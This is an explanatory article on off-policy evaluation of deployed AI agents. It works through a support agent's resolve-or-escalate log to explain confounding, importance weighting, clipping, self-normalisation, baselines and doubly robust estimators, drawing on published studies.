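# Judging deployed AI agents by the decisions they could have made: counterfactual evaluation from logs

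## What a log shows and what it leaves out

Counterfactual evaluation, also called off-policy evaluation, is a set of statistical methods for estimating how well a decision-making system would have done if it had decided differently. The methods use a log of the situations the system faced, what it did in each, and the outcome. They come partly from medical statistics, where researchers often have only patient records to learn from, and partly from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning about systems that learn by acting. Web companies adopted them to compare ways of choosing advertisements and news stories. More recently, researchers have applied them to language models and to AI agents, which are programs that use language models to take actions such as reissuing a bank card or transferring a customer to a person.

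Each decision in a log has three parts. The context is all the information the agent had when it chose. The action is what it did, and the outcome is the number that scores the result (much of the literature calls this the reward). Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2014), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, give the example of a website that picks an advertisement for each visitor. The context might be the visitor's location, the action is the advertisement, and the outcome is the payment the site receives if the visitor clicks. The log records whether the visitor clicked on the advertisement displayed, but not whether they would have clicked on a different one. Similarly, a hospital's records show how a patient fared on the treatment she received, but not how she would have fared on another.

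A log is like a table with a row for each decision and a column for every possible action, where only the cell for the action the agent took is filled in. Collecting more data adds rows, but each new row also has only one filled cell. The filled cells are not a random sample, because the agent chose which ones to fill. In ordinary supervised learning, by contrast, a labelled photograph can be used to score any classifier's answer. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010), an early paper on choosing news stories for readers, calls evaluation with this kind of partial feedback "frustratingly difficult" by comparison.

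A few definitions make the task precise. A policy is a rule that gives each available action a probability in each situation. It can be a line of hand-written code, a trained model, or an agent running with a particular prompt. The logging policy is the one that was running when the log was accumulating, and the target policy is the alternative whose performance someone wants to estimate. A policy's value is the average outcome it would get if it made all the decisions. In symbols, the value of a policy π is

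V(π) = Σₓ p(x) Σₐ π(a | x) q(x, a)

where p(x) is the share of cases with context x, π(a | x) is the probability that the policy takes action a in that context, and q(x, a) is the average outcome of that action there. Changing the policy changes π. The standard setting, which Dudík and colleagues adopt, takes p and q to stay as they were.

### A support agent with two actions

Suppose a company's support agent handles complaints, and for each one it either resolves the complaint itself or escalates it to a person. The figures here are invented. Simple complaints make up 60% of the total and complex ones 40%. In simple cases the share of satisfied customers is 0.9 if the agent resolves the complaint and 0.8 if it escalates. In complex cases the shares are 0.3 and 0.7. The agent resolves 90% of the simple complaints and half of the complex ones. Per 1,000 complaints, the log then looks like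 this on average:

| Complaint | Action | Number | Satisfied customers | Satisfaction rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple | Resolve | 540 | 486 | 0.9 |
| Simple | Escalate | 60 | 48 | 0.8 |
| Complex | Resolve | 200 | 60 | 0.3 |
| Complex | Escalate | 200 | 140 | 0.7 |

The propensity is the probability with which the logging policy chose the action it took. It is 0.9 for a simple complaint that the agent resolved, 0.1 for a simple complaint that it escalated, and 0.5 for any complex complaint. Many estimators use propensities to compute importance weights, which correct for a log's uneven mix of decisions.

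Of the 740 customers whose complaints the agent resolved, 546 were satisfied, a rate of 0.738. Of the 260 whose complaints it escalated, 188 were satisfied, a rate of 0.723. A manager who compares these rates directly might conclude that the agent should escalate less, since resolving seems slightly better.

Always escalating would beat always resolving by ten points, even though the raw averages put resolving ahead by a point and a half. If the agent escalated everything, its value would be 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.76. If it resolved everything, its value would be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66. The agent as it stands scores 0.734. Resolving looks better in the raw averages largely because the agent resolved easier complaints. Of the complaints it resolved, 73% were simple, compared with 23% of those it escalated.

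Resolving the simple complaints and escalating the complex ones has a higher value than either blanket rule, at 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.82. Regret is the value of the best policy in a stated set minus the value of the policy that ran. Here it is 0.82 − 0.734 = 0.086, or 86 fewer satisfied customers per 1,000 complaints. Of those 86, 80 come from the 200 complex complaints that the agent kept and 6 from the 60 simple complaints that it escalated.

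A decision rule's regret depends on which rules are in the stated set it is compared with. *Efficient Policy Learning* (Athey and Wager, 2017) measures regret against the best policy in a class that the practitioner has fixed beforehand to respect limits such as budget or fairness. In the example, the best rule sends 400 complaints per 1,000 to people, while the agent now sends 260. If the staff could take only 300, the best rule would escalate 300 of the complex complaints and resolve everything else, which scores 0.78. The same agent with the same log would then have a regret of 0.046.

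The raw averages can also change when neither the agent's skill nor the human staff's has changed. Switching to the best rule raises the satisfaction rate for complaints the agent resolves from 0.738 to 0.9 and lowers the rate for the staff from 0.723 to 0.7. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026), which describes agents at the bank Nubank, notes that support teams can typically raise satisfaction by letting the agent finish fewer cases, for instance by transferring hard cases or frustrated customers directly to people.

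### The same trap in real records

Bottou, Peters and colleagues retell a well-known medical case in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012). Open surgery for kidney stones succeeded in 78% of 350 patients, and a less invasive procedure succeeded in 83% of another 350. Yet surgery did better on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Doctors had mostly given the less invasive procedure to patients with small stones, who were easier to treat. If stone size were the only relevant difference between the two groups, surgery for all 700 patients would have succeeded about 83% of the time and the less invasive procedure about 78%, nearly the reverse of the raw rates.

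Bottou and colleagues found a similar reversal in logs from the Bing search engine. Users clicked on the second advertisement more often when the system had predicted many clicks for the top one (7.5% of pages against 6.2%). When the researchers split the pages by predicted clicks for the second advertisement, the relation reversed in both groups. They don't fully trust the split figures either, because an unrecorded factor could reverse the conclusion again. In the support example, the calculation is correct only because the log records whether each complaint was simple or complex.

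A version of this problem arises when a router, a program that assigns each query to one of several language models, sends the harder queries to the larger model. The larger model can then look worse in the logs than the smaller one, as Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) describe in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*. Running every model on every query could in principle supply the missing outcomes, but Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2025), in *Causal LLM Routing*, consider this prohibitively expensive and hard to keep current as new models appear.

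### Live tests and their price

The most trustworthy remedy is to stop the agent from choosing which cases get which treatment. An A/B test does this by assigning live cases at random to two policies. If the company sent complaints at random to an agent that always resolves or to one that always escalates, both would receive about the same 60/40 mix, and their averages would settle near 0.66 and 0.76. Random assignment also balances factors that nobody recorded.

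*Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) reports support-agent tests that randomised by customer and sent escalations from both groups to the same pool of operators. With separate pools, better staffing for one group could be mistaken for a better policy.

Bottou and colleagues point out that each such test needs a complete implementation of the proposed change, typically takes a couple of months, and uses up a limited supply of traffic. It also exposes real people to the worse policy. In the example, every 1,000 complaints sent to the agent that always resolves would result in 74 fewer satisfied customers than making no change. Gupta and colleagues launched each new version of their card-delivery agent on 1% of traffic, and used offline scores to discard unpromising versions. Counterfactual evaluation is attractive because it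 uses data the company already has. It estimates how a new policy would have performed during the period the log covers, rather than how it will perform.

An experiment at Alibaba resembles the support example and shows how much a live test can leave open. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 647 customer service workers on the company's Taobao marketplace in August 2024. Workers were randomly assigned either to supervise an AI agent on standardised chats or to handle every chat themselves, so the estimate of the overall effect is fairly reliable. On the chats eligible for AI, customer ratings fell by 0.412 points on a five-point scale.

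Escalation is harder to judge. The agent handled 11,069 chats, and 35% of them ended without any escalation. In the rest, either a monitoring algorithm or the supervising worker triggered a handover to the worker, so the escalated chats differ from the others as complex complaints differ from simple ones. To estimate how each chat would have gone without the agent, Wang and colleagues matched it to a similar one handled by a worker without AI, using twelve characteristics of the chat, the customer and the worker. When the algorithm had detected a technical problem beyond the agent's abilities, ratings were statistically indistinguishable from those of the matched chats. When it had detected a frustrated customer, ratings were 0.928 points lower. Chats with no escalation were also rated 0.858 points lower than their matches, despite being much shorter.

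The matched chats stand in for a person handling the conversation from the start. They don't show how an escalated chat would have gone if the agent had carried on, or if the handover had come five messages earlier, so these figures don't quite establish when the agent should escalate. Customers also rated only 17% of the chats in the experiment, so most chats have no rating even for the action that was taken.

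### Three different questions

Someone reading the support agent's log might want to know how another policy would have done on average, which action is better in a certain kind of case, or what would have happened in one particular case. The average is the easiest of these to estimate with off-policy methods, and the single case is the hardest. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) separates the first two questions for language models by distinguishing a model's average value across a population of users from its value in a given context, which is the one that matters for recommending a model to a particular user.

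A comparison within one kind of case has fewer records to draw on than an average over every kind. The support log has only 60 escalated simple complaints per 1,000. At that size, the 95% margin of error on the difference between resolving and escalating simple complaints is about 0.10, as large as the difference itself, while the margin on the value of the best rule is about 0.03. Real complaints come in far more than two kinds, so the gap in precision will usually be wider. An analyst can often choose a good policy without settling every comparison, however. Athey and Wager credit Kitagawa and Tetenov with showing that, when the propensities are known, an analyst can reliably find a nearly best policy in a limited class without an accurate model of all the effects.

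The analyst also partly decides what counts as a kind of case. Vegetabile (2021), in *On the Distinction Between "Conditional Average Treatment Effects" and "Individual Treatment Effects"*, constructs a randomised experiment in which a treatment's benefit grows as one characteristic moves away from its average and shrinks as another moves away from its own. Both patterns are correct averages over the same people, and a person who is unusual in both characteristics belongs both to a group that benefits more on average and to one that benefits less.

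Even a perfectly accurate average for the right group does not show what would have happened in a single case. If escalation satisfies 70% of customers with complex complaints, and the agent resolved one such complaint badly, the log does not show whether escalation would have satisfied that customer. Vegetabile shows that the effect on an individual can even have the opposite sign from the average effect on people with the same recorded characteristics.

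## Reweighting logged decisions

The support agent escalated only half of the complex complaints it received. A rule that escalated all of them would have produced twice as many escalations, so each one in the log can count as two. The agent resolved nine in ten simple complaints itself, so under a rule that resolves all of them, each of those records counts as 1.11. Records of actions the new rule would never take get a weight of zero. Inverse propensity scoring, the basic method of off-policy evaluation, uses this idea.

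Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published the method in 1952 for surveys that sample some people with higher probability than others, and statisticians still call it the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Doina Precup and co-authors introduced it to reinforcement learning around 2000. Bottou and colleagues applied it to Bing's advertising system, and Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, used it to train new policies from logs as well as to score existing ones.

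For a log of n records, with context xᵢ, action aᵢ and outcome rᵢ in record i, the estimate of a target policy's value is

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ, where wᵢ = π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ)

Here π is the target policy and π₀ the logging policy, so wᵢ is the importance weight and its denominator is the propensity. For the rule that resolves simple complaints and escalates complex ones, the log gives the following on average per 1,000 complaints:

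| Record | Number | Weight | Satisfied customers | Satisfied, after weighting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple, resolved | 540 | 1.11 | 486 | 540 |
| Simple, escalated | 60 | 0 | 48 | 0 |
| Complex, resolved | 200 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Complex, escalated | 200 | 2 | 140 | 280 |

The last column adds up to 820, so the estimate is 0.82, the rule's true value.

### Why the estimate is right on average

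The estimator is unbiased: if the company could collect many logs of the same kind, the estimates would average out to the true value. To see why, take the expected value of a single weighted outcome:

E[w r] = Σₓ p(x) Σₐ π₀(a | x) · [π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)] · E[r | x, a]

= Σₓ p(x) Σₐ π(a | x) · E[r | x, a]

= Σₓ p(x) Σₐ π(a | x) · q(x, a) = V(π)

The first line averages over the logged data, where contexts occur with frequency p(x) and the agent picks each action with probability π₀(a | x). The denominator of the weight is the same π₀ only if the propensities are correct.

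The second line cancels π₀, which works only if π₀ is positive for every action the target policy might take. The third line replaces E[r | x, a], the average outcome when the agent chose action a in context x, with q(x, a), the average outcome if it had taken a in every case with context x. These averages can differ if the agent's choice depended on something missing from the log. Averaging over n records doesn't change the expected value, so the result holds for the whole estimate.

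Stated exactly, the conditions are these:

- Overlap: π₀(a | x) > 0 wherever π(a | x) > 0.
- No hidden confounding: among cases with the same logged context, the agent's choice is independent of how each action would have turned out.
- Correct propensities: the denominator of each weight is the probability with which the agent really chose that action.
- No spillover: a case's outcome depends on the action in that case and not on the actions in other cases.

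In *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) call this version of overlap "weak" because it concerns a single target policy. The rule in the example never resolves a complex complaint, so evaluating it would not require any resolved complex complaints in the log. Strong overlap requires the logging policy to take each action some of the time in every context, so the same log can be used to evaluate any target policy. If the agent draws its actions at random, with probabilities that depend only on the logged context, there is no hidden confounding.

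Even when the agent's choices are randomised, one decision may still affect the outcomes of others. Bottou and colleagues call the assumption that this doesn't happen the isolation assumption, and say that it is only ever true up to a point. At Bing, a page crowded with advertisements may earn more today but make the user less likely to search tomorrow. In the support example, the new rule would send more complaints to the human staff, and a longer queue might lower their satisfaction rate below 0.7.

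The proof doesn't rely on a model of how customers behave, which is much of the method's appeal. The method also needs probabilities only for the part of the system that would change. Bing's advertising system, for example, has steps for finding eligible advertisements, scoring them, laying out the page and setting prices. When an analyst evaluates a new scoring model, the probabilities of the unchanged steps appear in both the numerator and the denominator of the weight, so they cancel.

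### How far off a single estimate can be

A company has one log, and the estimate from one log can be well off even when all the conditions hold. If the records are independent, the variance of the estimate is

Var(V̂) = (1/n) [ Σₓ p(x) Σₐ (π(a | x)² / π₀(a | x)) · E[r² | x, a] − V(π)² ]

The propensity is in the denominator, so actions that the agent rarely took but the target policy often takes dominate the sum. In the example, the bracket is 1.16 − 0.67 = 0.49. With 1,000 records, the standard error is 0.022, so the 95% margin is about ±0.043. Running the rule live on 1,000 complaints would give a standard error of 0.012.

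Only 47% of that variance comes from differences in satisfaction among customers with the same kind of complaint and the same treatment. About 51% comes from randomness in the agent's choice of actions, and the remaining 2% from the mix of simple and complex complaints. The randomness in the agent's choices carries no information about customers, and most refinements of the method are meant to remove it.

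One way to make the weights less extreme is to weight by the probability of an action's consequence rather than of the action itself. Bottou and colleagues randomised a threshold that determines which advertisements Bing displays prominently. Users see only the resulting page, and many different thresholds produce the same page. Weighting by the probability of the page therefore gives tighter intervals without adding bias.

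Analysts often summarise the damage done by uneven weights as an effective sample size, usually computed as

n_eff = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

The effective sample size is n if all the weights are equal and 1 if one record has all the weight. In the example it is 682, or 68% of the log.

In principle, effective sample size compares the variance of the estimate with the variance from running the target policy itself. By that definition, the 1,000 records are equivalent to only about 300 records from the target policy, not the 682 given by the usual formula. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, traced the approximations used to derive this formula and found several of them hard to justify. The formula ignores outcomes, so it gives the same answer whether the records with large weights have steady outcomes or erratic ones. It also can't fall below 1, even when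 the true variance is infinite. Martino and Elvira (2026), in *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures*, report that the formula is still the most widely used version, and describe it and its common alternatives as rather rough approximations.

A low effective sample size is a good reason to distrust an estimate, but an estimate can also be unreliable when the effective sample size is high. Suppose the agent had never escalated a complex complaint. Only the 540 simple complaints it resolved would have any weight, and because their weights would be equal, the effective sample size would be 540. The log would still hold no information about how the rule does on complex complaints, which are 40% of the total. The average weight is a useful extra check. It should be close to 1, and here it would be 0.6.

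### Clipping large weights

Rare actions can make plain weighting useless. Suppose that 1% of complaints concern fraud, that the agent escalates one fraud complaint in 1,000, and that the new rule escalates them all. About 99 in 100 logs of this size would contain no escalated fraud complaint. The remaining log would contain one, with a weight of 1,000. If that customer was satisfied, this record would raise the estimate to about 1.8, on a scale with a maximum of 1. If escalation satisfies 70% of these customers, the standard error rises from 0.022 to about 0.09. Yet ignoring fraud complaints could bias the estimate by at most 0.01.

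Clipping limits the weights, which reduces variance but adds bias. Swaminathan and Joachims replace any weight above a chosen maximum M with M. Bottou and colleagues set weights above a threshold to zero. When outcomes can't be negative, both versions push the estimate downwards, and lowering the limit increases the bias and reduces the variance.

Clipping adds too much bias for the variance it removes when the large weights belong to common cases. Capping the weights at 1.5 in the original example would lower the standard error only from 0.022 to 0.019 but would move the expected estimate from 0.82 to 0.75. Swaminathan and Joachims suggest a rule of thumb for M, which is to divide the largest propensity in the log by the smallest. In this example the result is 9, which would leave every weight unchanged.

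Setting large weights to zero lets the analyst bound the bias. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1, the discarded part of the value is at least 0 and at most 1 minus the average remaining weight. In the example, a threshold of 1.5 would discard the escalated complex complaints, leaving an estimate of 0.54 and an average weight of 0.6. The true value would then lie between 0.54 and 0.94, before allowing for sampling error. More records from the same agent would not narrow that range. Bottou and colleagues advise changing how the system randomises if the range from discarded weights is wide, and collecting more of the same data if ordinary sampling error is the larger problem. They set their threshold at the fifth-largest weight in the log, though they admit that the theory calls for choosing it before seeing the data.

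### Self-normalisation and baselines

Suppose the agent happens to escalate 220 of the 400 complex complaints instead of 200, with satisfaction rates unchanged. Plain weighting now gives 0.848, since the 20 extra records each count double. The weights add up to 1,040 rather than 1,000, which reveals the problem, and dividing by 1,040 brings the estimate back to 0.815. This is self-normalisation, which statisticians know as the Hájek estimator:

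V̂_SN = Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

Because the denominator is now random too, the estimate is slightly biased. The bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n, faster than the standard error, so it hardly matters in a large log. In the example, self-normalisation cuts the standard error from 0.022 to 0.0156 and the 95% margin to about 0.03. It also keeps the estimate within the range of the observed outcomes.

Self-normalisation relies on the weights averaging 1 in the long run, which requires overlap and correct propensities. If the agent had never escalated a complex complaint, the self-normalised estimate would be 0.9, the satisfaction rate for simple complaints alone. Bottou and colleagues reject the method for Bing because parts of their system go unexplored. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) describes a worse problem, in which training can raise a policy's self-normalised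 score by moving its choices away from anything in the data.

Plain weighting has an odd property that leads to another remedy. If the company counts dissatisfied customers instead of satisfied ones and subtracts the result from 1, it is asking the same question of the same log, but the standard error falls from 0.022 to 0.017. Most customers are satisfied, so counting the dissatisfied ones means that fewer records contribute a large number. More generally, an analyst can subtract any fixed baseline β from every outcome before weighting and add it back afterwards:

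V̂_β = β + (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ (rᵢ − β)

This is unbiased for any β fixed in advance, since the weights average 1. Setting β to 0 gives plain weighting, and setting it to 1 amounts to counting dissatisfied customers. Jeunen and Gupta (2026) proved in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation* that in large logs self-normalisation behaves like a baseline equal to the target policy's own value. The best baseline, the covariance of w and wr divided by the variance of w, is usually different, and it does at least as well as self-normalisation once the log is large enough.

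In the support example, the best baseline is 0.73 rather than 0.82, and it lowers the standard error negligibly, from 0.0156 to 0.0155. Jeunen and Gupta expect larger gains when the two policies differ more, but they still regard self-normalisation as a convenient default for very small logs. Estimating the best baseline from the same log brings back a small bias, which an analyst can avoid by estimating the baseline on one part of the log and applying it to another.

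The choice of zero point matters more when an algorithm searches for the best policy than when an analyst scores one. If the algorithm minimises the estimated number of dissatisfied customers, a policy that never chooses the logged action gets a weight of zero on every logged decision, and so a perfect score. Swaminathan and Joachims shift the outcomes so that such a policy gets the worst possible score. They also add a penalty proportional to the estimate's standard error, because a search over many policies otherwise tends to pick one that is unlike the logging policy and scores well by chance.

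### Keeping only the records that match

If the logging policy chose actions uniformly at random, the analyst can evaluate a new policy without explicit weights. For each record in the log, the analyst checks what the new policy would do in that context, keeps the record if that choice matches the logged action, and discards it otherwise. The average outcome of the kept records is the estimate. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* sketched this procedure, and *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) analysed it in detail. Li and colleagues call it "replay", but that word now also means running a model again from a recorded situation, so "rejection evaluator" is a clearer name.

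With K possible actions, each record has a 1/K chance of matching the evaluated policy's choice, regardless of context, so the kept records have the same mix of contexts as live traffic. For a policy that always makes the same choice in a given context, the result is identical to that of self-normalised weighting, because every match has weight K and every mismatch has weight zero. The drawback is that many records are discarded. Yahoo's front page had about 20 articles to choose from at any moment, so roughly 19 out of 20 records would go unused.

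The rejection evaluator can score an algorithm that learns as it goes. The algorithm sees only the kept records, and Li and colleagues prove that any sequence of them is as likely as it would be in live use. Their proof that the evaluator is exactly unbiased assumes an endless stream of records. For a fixed policy and a finite log of L records, they show that the error shrinks roughly in proportion to √(K/L).

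No such guarantee holds for learning algorithms in general. Li and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that always chooses a good action or always chooses a bad one, depending on a coin flip in the first case it sees. Its average score is 0.5, but any single run gives 0 or 1, however long the log is.

An analyst can adapt the evaluator to a non-uniform log by also discarding some of the over-represented matches. In the support example, keeping all 200 escalated complex complaints and a random 300 of the 540 resolved simple ones restores the 60/40 mix. The standard error is then 0.017, compared with 0.0156 for self-normalised weighting, which uses all 740 matching records.

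### Comparing two policies

A company deciding whether to replace its agent mostly cares about the difference between the two policies' values, which is 0.086 in the example. Both values are estimated from the same records, so some of the error cancels. The standard error of the difference is 0.016 with plain weighting and 0.010 with the best baseline, so even a log of 1,000 complaints would provide enough evidence to favour the new rule, if the conditions hold.

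The same mathematics applies to live tests. Jeunen (2026) showed in *Unifying On- and Off-Policy Variance Reduction Methods* that the usual analysis of an A/B test, subtracting one group's average from the other's, is inverse propensity scoring with the best baseline. Here the action is assigning a customer to one policy or the other, and the propensity is the assigned policy's share of the traffic.

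The usual analysis of a live test, which compares group averages, wastes information because cases that both policies would have treated identically add only noise to the comparison. *Accelerating A/B-Tests with Counterfactual Estimation* (Jeunen, 2026) therefore weights each live outcome by the difference between the two policies' probabilities of the action taken, divided by the overall probability of that action in the test. In a live test that split 1,000 complaints evenly between the current agent and the new rule, comparing group averages would give a standard error of 0.026. Jeunen's weights with the best baseline would give 0.013, so they would need only about a quarter of the traffic to achieve the same precision as the usual analysis.

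In *Variance-Optimal Counterfactual Policy Design for Sample-Efficient Online A/B Testing*, Gupta and Maji (2026) also change which actions the test samples, favouring those on which the policies disagree and whose outcomes are hard to predict. In simulations, their best design matched the accuracy of an evenly split A/B test with 39% to 51% of the traffic.

Analysts now have many versions of the estimator but little guidance on which to use, as Jeunen (2025) notes in *Meta Off-Policy Estimation*. The choice can change the conclusion, which *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) lists as a known limitation of off-policy evaluation. Jeunen combines several estimates from the same log, accounting for how strongly their errors are correlated. On one campaign in a public dataset from the fashion retailer ZOZOTOWN, the combined confidence interval was 47% as wide as the best single estimator's,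 though the gains on the other campaigns were smaller.

The best single estimator was doubly robust. Doubly robust estimators replace the fixed baseline with a prediction for each context and action. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) calls this type "a natural default in finite samples".

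## Combining an outcome model with reweighting

An analyst can also predict the outcomes that a log is missing. In the direct method, the analyst fits a model q̂(x, a) that predicts the average outcome of each action in each context. The estimate is then the average prediction for the actions that the target policy would take in the logged contexts:

V̂_DM = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) q̂(xᵢ, a)

The formula contains no propensities, so a rare action can't get a huge weight. The estimate usually varies much less from log to log than a weighted one, but its accuracy depends entirely on the outcome model.

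With two kinds of complaint and two actions, the model can be a table of the four satisfaction rates in the log. It estimates a satisfaction rate of 0.82 for the rule that resolves simple complaints and escalates complex ones. The standard error is 0.0154 for 1,000 complaints, about the same as weighting with the best baseline. A real agent's context includes the text of the complaint and the customer's history, which almost never repeat exactly, so the model has to generalise from similar cases and can do so wrongly.

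Suppose the model distinguishes between the two actions for simple complaints but not for complex ones. The agent escalated half of the complex complaints, satisfying 70% of those customers, and resolved the other half, satisfying 30%. The model therefore predicts 0.5 for either action, and the direct estimate is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74.

More data would not fix this bias. The 95% margin is about 0.03 with 1,000 complaints and about 0.003 with 100,000, but the estimate stays centred on 0.74. Half of the customers with complex complaints are satisfied under the current agent, so the estimate for that group stays around 0.5 however many records are added. Farajtabar, Chow and Ghavamzadeh note in *More Robust Doubly Robust Off-policy Evaluation* (2018) that this kind of bias is hard to measure, because an analyst rarely knows how far a class of models is from the truth.

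The size of the mistake also depends on the logging policy. If the agent had escalated 80% of the complex complaints, the same model would have predicted 0.62. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) explains more generally that analysts fit the model without considering the target policy, so it may be accurate mainly for actions that policy would never take.

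### Correcting the predictions

The log offers a check on the model, because the agent did escalate 200 complex complaints. The model predicted a satisfaction rate of 0.5 for them and the actual rate was 0.7. A doubly robust estimator reweights errors like this one to match the target policy, and adds the result to the direct estimate:

V̂_DR = (1/n) Σᵢ [ Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) q̂(xᵢ, a) + wᵢ (rᵢ − q̂(xᵢ, aᵢ)) ]

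The sum over a is the direct method's prediction for record i. The difference rᵢ − q̂(xᵢ, aᵢ) is the residual, the amount by which the logged outcome exceeded the prediction for the logged action, and wᵢ is the usual importance weight. The formula reduces to inverse propensity scoring if q̂ is zero everywhere, and to weighting with a fixed baseline if q̂ is a constant.

In the example, the 200 escalated complex complaints each have a weight of 2, and their average residual is 0.2. They add 200 × 2 × 0.2 / 1,000 = 0.08. The residuals of the resolved simple complaints average zero, so the estimate is 0.74 + 0.08 = 0.82, the true value.

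The statisticians Cassel, Särndal and Wretman proposed an estimator of this form in 1976. Dudík, Langford and Li applied it to evaluating policies from logs.

### Why the two errors multiply

The recorded propensity, π̂₀, may differ from the true one, π₀. The errors in the two parts of the estimator are

Δ(x, a) = q̂(x, a) − q(x, a)

δ(x, a) = 1 − π₀(a | x) / π̂₀(a | x)

Suppose that overlap holds, that there is no hidden confounding, and that the analyst fitted the model on other data. The expected contribution of one record is then

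E = Σₓ p(x) [ Σₐ π(a | x) q̂(x, a) + Σₐ π₀(a | x) · (π(a | x) / π̂₀(a | x)) · (q(x, a) − q̂(x, a)) ]

= Σₓ p(x) Σₐ π(a | x) [ q(x, a) + Δ(x, a) − (1 − δ(x, a)) Δ(x, a) ]

= V(π) + Σₓ p(x) Σₐ π(a | x) Δ(x, a) δ(x, a)

The second line substitutes q + Δ for q̂ and 1 − δ for π₀/π̂₀. The bias is therefore the average of Δ × δ over the target policy's actions, and it is zero if either error is zero. By the same steps, the bias is the average of Δ for the direct method and the average of −qδ for plain reweighting.

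Suppose the log records a propensity of 0.8 instead of 0.5 for the escalated complex complaints. Their weight falls from 2 to 1.25, and the correction falls from 0.08 to 0.05. The doubly robust estimate is then 0.79. The formula agrees: Δ is −0.2, δ is 1 − 0.5/0.8 = 0.375, and these cases are 40% of the total, so the bias is 0.4 × (−0.2) × 0.375 = −0.03. In a large log, the three methods would settle at these values:

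| What is wrong | Direct method | Plain reweighting | Doubly robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Outcome model | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Propensity | 0.82 | 0.715 | 0.82 |
| Both | 0.74 | 0.715 | 0.79 |

Tsiatis and Davidian (2007) write in *Comment* that double robustness "still engenders some confusion and disagreement". The method is not guaranteed to work when both the outcome model and the weights are wrong, although it is often said to. In the last row of the table, its estimate is closer to the true value than the other two but still wrong, and collecting more data would not correct it.

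If the outcome model and the recorded propensities are both wrong, the combined estimate can be worse than the outcome model alone. If the log recorded the propensity as 0.2, the weight would be 5 and the estimate would be 0.94. Its error would be 0.12, compared with 0.08 for the outcome model alone. In this example, the correction increases the error whenever the recorded propensity is less than half the true one.

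The estimate is also right on average if either the model or the propensity is right in each case, because the product of their errors is then always zero. For example, the model can be wrong only about complex complaints and the propensities wrong only for simple ones.

If the software records the exact probabilities from which the agent draws its actions, δ is zero and the estimate is unbiased with any outcome model, so the choice of model affects only precision. Overlap is still necessary. If the agent had never escalated a complex complaint, the log would contain no residuals for that action, and the estimate would rely on the model's uncorrected prediction for 40% of cases.

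### The experiments of 2011

Dudík and colleagues needed test problems with known answers, so they converted nine public classification datasets, each with 4 to 26 possible labels, into logs. They trained a classifier on half the examples and used it as the target policy. For each example in the other half, they picked a label at random and revealed only whether it was correct. They then estimated the classifier's error rate from these partial records, compared it with the rate on the complete labels, and repeated the process 500 times.

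The doubly robust estimator had the lowest typical error, or tied for it, on eight of the nine datasets. On the ninth, its error was 0.001 higher than that of plain reweighting. Its advantage was largest where reweighting was noisy. On a dataset of printed capital letters, its typical error was 0.030, compared with 0.049 for reweighting and 0.213 for the direct method. On several of the other larger datasets, reweighting did about equally well.

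The direct method used a linear model, and its typical error equalled its bias to three decimal places on every dataset. More records would therefore have removed almost none of its error. It still beat reweighting on the two smallest datasets, which had 214 and 336 examples.

The gains were larger when the researchers used the estimates to train new classifiers. On a dataset of handwritten digits, one learning algorithm's error rate was 64% with reweighted data and 9% with doubly robust estimates. In a separate test on visits to an internet portal, the doubly robust estimator reduced the typical error by an average of 13.6%.

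In a longer 2014 version of the paper, Dudík and colleagues added a test on real search results, using the probabilities the search engine had recorded. They estimated the known value of the policy that had been running. The direct method's estimate was 21% too high, even though its estimates varied by only about 1% between subsets of the data. Plain reweighting came within 0.5%, and the doubly robust estimate was 2.6% too low, probably because the recorded probabilities were slightly off.

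As the 2011 paper predicted, the technique has largely become common practice. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* uses it as its main estimator. Jeunen points out that the usual regression adjustments in A/B tests, such as CUPED, are mathematically equivalent to the technique.

### Cross-fitting

The bias formula assumes that the analyst fitted the outcome model on other data. A flexible model fitted on the same records can partly memorise their outcomes. In the extreme case, it reproduces every logged outcome, so all the residuals are zero and the doubly robust estimate equals the direct estimate, however badly the model predicts new cases.

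Setting aside part of the log for fitting solves this but wastes records. Cross-fitting uses all of them:

1. Split the log at random into several parts, say five.
2. Fit the outcome model on four parts, along with a propensity model if the propensities are unknown.
3. Use the fitted models to compute the contribution of each record in the fifth part.
4. Repeat until each part has had its turn, then average all the contributions.

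The prediction for each record does not depend on that record's own outcome. The standard error is the standard deviation of the contributions divided by √n, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

This interval is reliable only if the bias is small compared with the standard error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The errors of flexible machine-learning models usually shrink more slowly, so the bias of a direct estimate can become much larger than its standard error. The doubly robust bias is a product of two errors, so it shrinks faster than 1/√n if, for example, each error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4). *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) also cites this standard condition.

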